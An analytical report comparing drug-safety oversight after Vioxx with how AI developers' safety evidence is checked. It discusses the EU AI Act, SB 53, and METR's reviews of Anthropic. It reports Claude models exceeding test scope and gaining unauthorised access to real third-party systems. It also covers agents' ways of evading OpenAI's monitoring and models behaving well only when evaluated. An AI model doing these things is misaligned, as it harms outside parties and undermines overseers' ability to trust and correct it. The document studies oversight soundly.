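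Sentinel can also search for harms nobody has suspected, which avoids some of the hindsight in the replays of the Vioxx data. The software scans many diagnoses for any that are unusually common after people start a drug. The FDA had done this for eight products by December 2025. Most of the alerts described in the Operations Center's assessment matched known side effects or illnesses the patients already had. Two led to a formal follow-up, and the FDA closed both at the first stage. Eight products are too few to show how well the method finds new dangers.

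Drug companies help pay for Sentinel and negotiate its funding, but they do not choose its studies. In December 2025 they asked for more access to its data and more explanation of when the FDA considers the system inadequate. The FDA wants its own staff, rather than contractors, to run the analyses in the next version. HigherGov lists an 18-month contract from March 2026, worth up to $31.7 million, to keep the present system going until then. The current fee programme expires in September 2027, and Congress must pass a new law to continue it, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The FDA also has fewer people to act on Sentinel's findings, since it reportedly lost 20 percent of its full-time staff in 2025, according to DLA Piper.

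### Europe's safety committee

In 2010, the EU adopted a new law on pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm. The law took effect in mid-2012 and created the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, or PRAC, to assess the risks of medicines across Europe. Regulators had relied mainly on reports of individual cases. Under the new approach, they try to manage a drug's risks for as long as it is on sale, with plans that can require its maker to do further studies. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Still feeling the Vioxx pain* (2014), Richard Bergström, the head of the European drug industry's association, attributed the law partly to Vioxx and partly to a French scandal over the drug Mediator.

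In June 2013, in one of its early reviews, the European Medicines Agency's safety committee (PRAC) concluded that diclofenac's heart risk was similar to that of COX-2 inhibitors, though its benefits still outweighed its risks. Diclofenac was the older NSAID that Merck had compared with etoricoxib in a large trial. The review cast doubt on a comparison that had made etoricoxib look acceptable, and regulators need this kind of assessment from someone other than the drug's sponsor.

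European regulators also now ask for the kind of study they did not require for Vioxx in 2003. In a more recent safety review, they kept the weight-loss drug Mysimba on sale but told its maker, Currax, to investigate its long-term effects on the heart, Pink Sheet reports. Patients may get an answer about the drug's heart risk, but it will come from the manufacturer.

### Too weak or too cautious?

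Some critics want more independent evidence but don't want regulators to remove more drugs. Harlan Krumholz, a Yale cardiologist who testified for patients suing Merck, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that side-effect reports were "wholly inadequate" for detecting a harm like heart attacks. He wanted independent analysts to act as a check on companies' enthusiasm for their products. But he would have preferred Merck to release all its data and keep selling Vioxx, so that patients could decide for themselves. Alan Silman, a rheumatologist who had sat on the VIGOR trial's safety board, also thought the withdrawal was a mistake. He said the board had probably lacked some of the information it needed, and he had not joined an industry-funded safety board since.

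In March 2026 the FDA replaced its separate reporting systems with a single platform, according to Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Launches Unified Adverse Event Monitoring System to Enhance Transparency and Efficiency* (2026). That should make side-effect reports easier to search, but Krumholz's complaint about them still applies, because doctors have to suspect the drug before they report a side effect.

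Others worry more that requiring large heart trials before every approval would keep useful drugs from patients for years. The Institute of Medicine's committee accepted that the FDA had to weigh this delay. The compromise since 2007 has been to approve drugs on limited evidence and answer more of the safety questions later. The Hospitalist, citing a 2017 study by Ross and colleagues, reported that most of the trials behind approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and last six months or less. The approval studies of the first COX-2 inhibitors were similar in size and length. The compromise therefore depends on companies finishing the later studies, and many of those studies are late.

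Independent evidence can also help patients get a drug. Clozapine, an antipsychotic for people whom other treatments have not helped, can cause a dangerous shortage of white blood cells. For years an FDA programme required proof of regular blood tests, which made the drug harder to get. In November 2024, after seeing evidence that included Sentinel's data, the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the programme's main requirements were unnecessary. The FDA ended the programme in June 2025.

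## The parallel with safety evidence supplied by AI developers

The companies that build advanced AI models also produce most of the evidence about whether those models are safe. A developer chooses the tests, runs them and summarises the results, much as Merck did with its trials. Several governments, public institutes and outside evaluators may then judge the model from the same summary. If the tests missed a danger, all of them could miss it too, a common-cause failure like the one in the Vioxx reviews. The parallel is limited to how overseers get their evidence, and nobody has shown that an AI model in public use carries a hidden harm like that of Vioxx.

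Comparisons between AI and medicines go back at least to Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), which proposed an agency that could keep some algorithms off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe and effective. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied the FDA as a model for overseeing large general-purpose AI in *Safe before sale* (2023). Both draw heavily on the FDA's power to require such evidence before a product is sold. Vioxx is a poor example for that argument, because the FDA had this power in 1999 and approved the drug. The case is more useful for understanding what regulators can find out and do once a product is in use.

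### What developers must hand over

The EU's AI Act is binding, and developers can sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. A company that signs must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework for its most capable models and a report on each one, including its risk assessment and test results. Under the code, independent evaluators chosen by the company should also test each of these models, unless the company cannot find anyone qualified or can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed.

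California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part, but they do not have to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, is due to take effect in January 2027.

| Rules | What the developer hands over | Who outside the company can insist on testing |
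|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Framework, model reports and serious incidents, to the AI Office | The European Commission, through the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Public framework and model reports; incidents and summaries of risk from internal use, to the state | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with incidents due within 72 hours | Nobody |

The European power is strong on paper. If the Commission can't judge compliance from a company's documents, or suspects a serious risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts, and demand access, including to source code. It can also fine the company or restrict the model. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began in August 2026, so there is little experience of how the Commission will use them. The EU's drug committee could have recommended suspending rofecoxib in 2003 but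 left the drug on sale.

California's law relies on disclosure and forbids AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. The law would discourage fabrication, but it might not have caught the switch in counting rules in Merck's report on deaths in its Alzheimer's trials.

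### A review from the company's own report

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published a risk report in August 2026 that covered its models up to 15 July. One section dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low in February to low.

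Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that rating on eight claims. They include the claims that the models probably do not hide strong capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour would very probably have been detected, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from lesser forms of misalignment. The models included Claude Mythos 5 and one known only as Model 2, which the company has no plans to release.

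In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained more than the public version, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and its comments led to small wording changes but did not change the conclusions.

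Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, and much less on the safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

The FDA's medical reviewers took a similar position on Merck's heart data in 1999, but METR's doubts, unlike theirs, were public within about two months of the report. METR's agreement will also soon be out of date, because one model being too weak to cause a catastrophe is no assurance that a stronger successor trained and monitored in the same way will be safe.

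The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There may be a good reason to withhold such examples, since describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. Still, outsiders who read only the public version had a more favourable picture than the evaluators did, and they could not tell how much more favourable it was.

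METR's earlier reviews show that even a little outside evidence can add a lot. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate scientific research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion without other evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field.

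The lack of public reports is fairly good evidence in that case, because it would be hard to overlook an entire field of research being automated. It would be much weaker evidence against a subtle fault. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about the same model, also based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident. Doctors could also have said in Vioxx's first year that the drug had been in public use without a major incident.

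### Evidence the public cannot see

METR had far better access for its next project, which studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The question matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to test each model before the next one arrives. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

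METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty was large, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Possible reasons are that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

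An outside statistician would want to examine that gap, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable motive if one fears a race between companies, but a company protecting its commercial lead would give the same reason.

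METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what they are missing. With Vioxx, outsiders learned about some placebo trials only through lawsuits.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

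The public wording may well have been accurate. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration it had measured. Taking the central estimate of a doubling, the speed-up due to AI alone would be:

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

But 1.2 is also less than 2, and someone who read only the public report could not tell which figure was closer to the truth. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for research that AI accelerates. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models,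 not on what it had observed in current ones.

### Tests that outsiders run themselves

An overseer that runs its own tests does not have to rely on the developer's claims. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

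That is 21 percent of runs, with a 95 percent interval from about 11 to 35 percent. The figure comes from one unusual setup and does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. Still, drug regulators lacked this kind of result, a count from a government's own experiment. AISI published it on 4 August, ten days before Anthropic's risk report.

Governments also test AI systems together. The American and British institutes jointly examined an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, and a wider international network has since held joint exercises, including one on AI agents in 2025. This pools scarce expertise and makes results easier to compare, but institutes that agree on one set of tests will all miss whatever those tests leave out. The shared guideline on how many patients to study had much the same drawback in drug regulation.

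A shared testing setup has already caused problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, separate from AISI's test, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. All four occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

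Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. The search missed some transcripts, including those that contained the fourth incident, and the company discovered the omission only when assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, so an outsider could usefully repeat the search with the same records and a different model.

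METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) is another example of what direct testing adds. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to this stage for its most capable models. Someone reading only a summary of the system's results would probably not have found these gaps.

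Outside evaluators can also examine several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that studied the risk from AI agents the companies use internally. An evaluator who sees four companies' systems may notice a shared weakness, whereas each company sees only its own systems. The FDA examined painkillers from different makers together only after Merck withdrew Vioxx.

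However, few such evaluators exist, and governments rely on the same ones. METR is a partner of AISI, belongs to an American government consortium on AI safety and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Nothing suggests that these bodies adopt its views uncritically. But if all three reached the same verdict on a model, it would be a mistake to treat their verdicts as independent without asking how much of the work METR did.

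### Where the comparison breaks down

The most encouraging difference is that anyone with an account can test a released model, quickly and at little cost. Merck would have needed thousands of patients to detect a doubling of heart attacks reliably. With an AI model, a researcher can repeat a test a thousand times. If a dangerous behaviour never appears, the 95 percent upper limit on its true rate in that test is about:

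3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3 percent

That is impressive for a cheap experiment, but it would still be consistent with up to 3,000 occurrences in a million uses. Outsiders also need the developer's help to test a model without its safeguards or a model that never goes on sale, such as Model 2.

Models can sometimes distinguish an evaluation from real use, and a model that behaved well only under evaluation would pass any number of them. An artery, by contrast, clots in the same way whether or not anyone is running a trial. Evaluation awareness was METR's main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). In the August report, Anthropic lists it as a limitation and concedes that it may be more common than the company believes. More runs would not solve this problem, just as enrolling more patients in VIGOR would not have made up for the lack of a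 placebo group.

AI models also change far faster than drugs. Rofecoxib was the same molecule in 2004 as in 1999, so a trial from 2000 remained informative while the drug was on sale, and researchers could combine each new trial with earlier ones. METR's misalignment review, published on 20 October, covered models as they stood on 15 July. That three-month gap is short by the standards of drug regulation, but it is long enough for the findings to be out of date at a company that may be improving its models twice as fast as before.

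Perhaps the deepest difference is that AI safety has no agreed outcome to count. Doctors can usually tell whether a patient has had a heart attack, and Merck's outside panels could check. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in her own name, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of alignment, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Like the ulcer counts from endoscopies in the early COX-2 trials, such scores are easy to collect and probably related to the harm that matters, but they are no substitute for measuring it.

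Cotra therefore thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to confirm or refute. She wants outside investigators to generate far more evidence of their own. This is a serious objection to drawing any lessons from drug regulation, because an AI regulator that copied the FDA's procedures today would have no accepted standard for judging the evidence that companies submitted.

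### Separate data, raw results and the power to order tests

The case for separate data survives that objection, and is arguably stronger for it. When nobody knows which test is the right one, it is risky to let one company choose them all. The usual reply is that independent testing costs too much, but METR's study of Anthropic took only about 28 person-weeks. Suppose that the four companies in METR's pilot each had four reviews of that size a year:

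4 × 4 × 28 ≈ 450 person-weeks

That is about ten people working full time. New experiments would need more staff and a lot of computing power, but would still cost little compared with a large drug trial.

Finding the ten people is harder. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators need expertise in how tests can go wrong and independence, with no shares in the company they assess. It is hard to meet both requirements in a young field where most of the experts work for developers or know people who do. Expertise and access are not enough either. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, also stressed tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

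The incidents at Anthropic most directly support the lesson about access to raw results, because just preparing transcripts for an outsider exposed a gap in the company's own search. AI developers have a better case for secrecy than Merck had, since details of a model's weaknesses might help an attacker in a way that a list of heart attacks would not. Anthropic also regards information about its training and computing power as commercially sensitive. Someone could steal such material from any organisation that holds it. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own, in March and May. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive but treated both as near-misses.

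This is a good argument against publishing everything, but a weak one against letting several qualified outsiders see the evidence in confidence, since drug regulators have handled trade secrets for decades. Cotra would go further and publish as much of the evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists could judge whether the evaluators had done a good job, though she accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. A workable minimum might be for the company to publish its counts and the rules behind them, so that a switch like the one in Merck's count of deaths would be visible.

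Voluntary arrangements look weakest on the power to order tests. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Similarly close ties to a client might require an accountant to give up the audit.

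Gyges is right about authority but perhaps underestimates METR's independence. METR called its host's safety case far from adequate, which a captured evaluator would probably not have done. But a company that disliked such findings could end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Under the terms announced in October, the company can also still require some redactions.

A legal power to order tests of AI models would have to work differently from the one that the FDA gained in 2007. After VIGOR, any competent regulator could identify the missing trial. An AI regulator often could not say in advance which test would settle the matter, and a fixed list of tests would soon become obsolete or a target for developers to train towards. The power is most useful after a specific finding. For example, after AISI saw the behaviour in 9 of 43 runs, a regulator could have ordered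 the developer to give a second laboratory the same model, with its safeguards off, to find out whether the behaviour recurred in a different setup. The European Commission can now legally demand that kind of access, while California and New York would have to request it.
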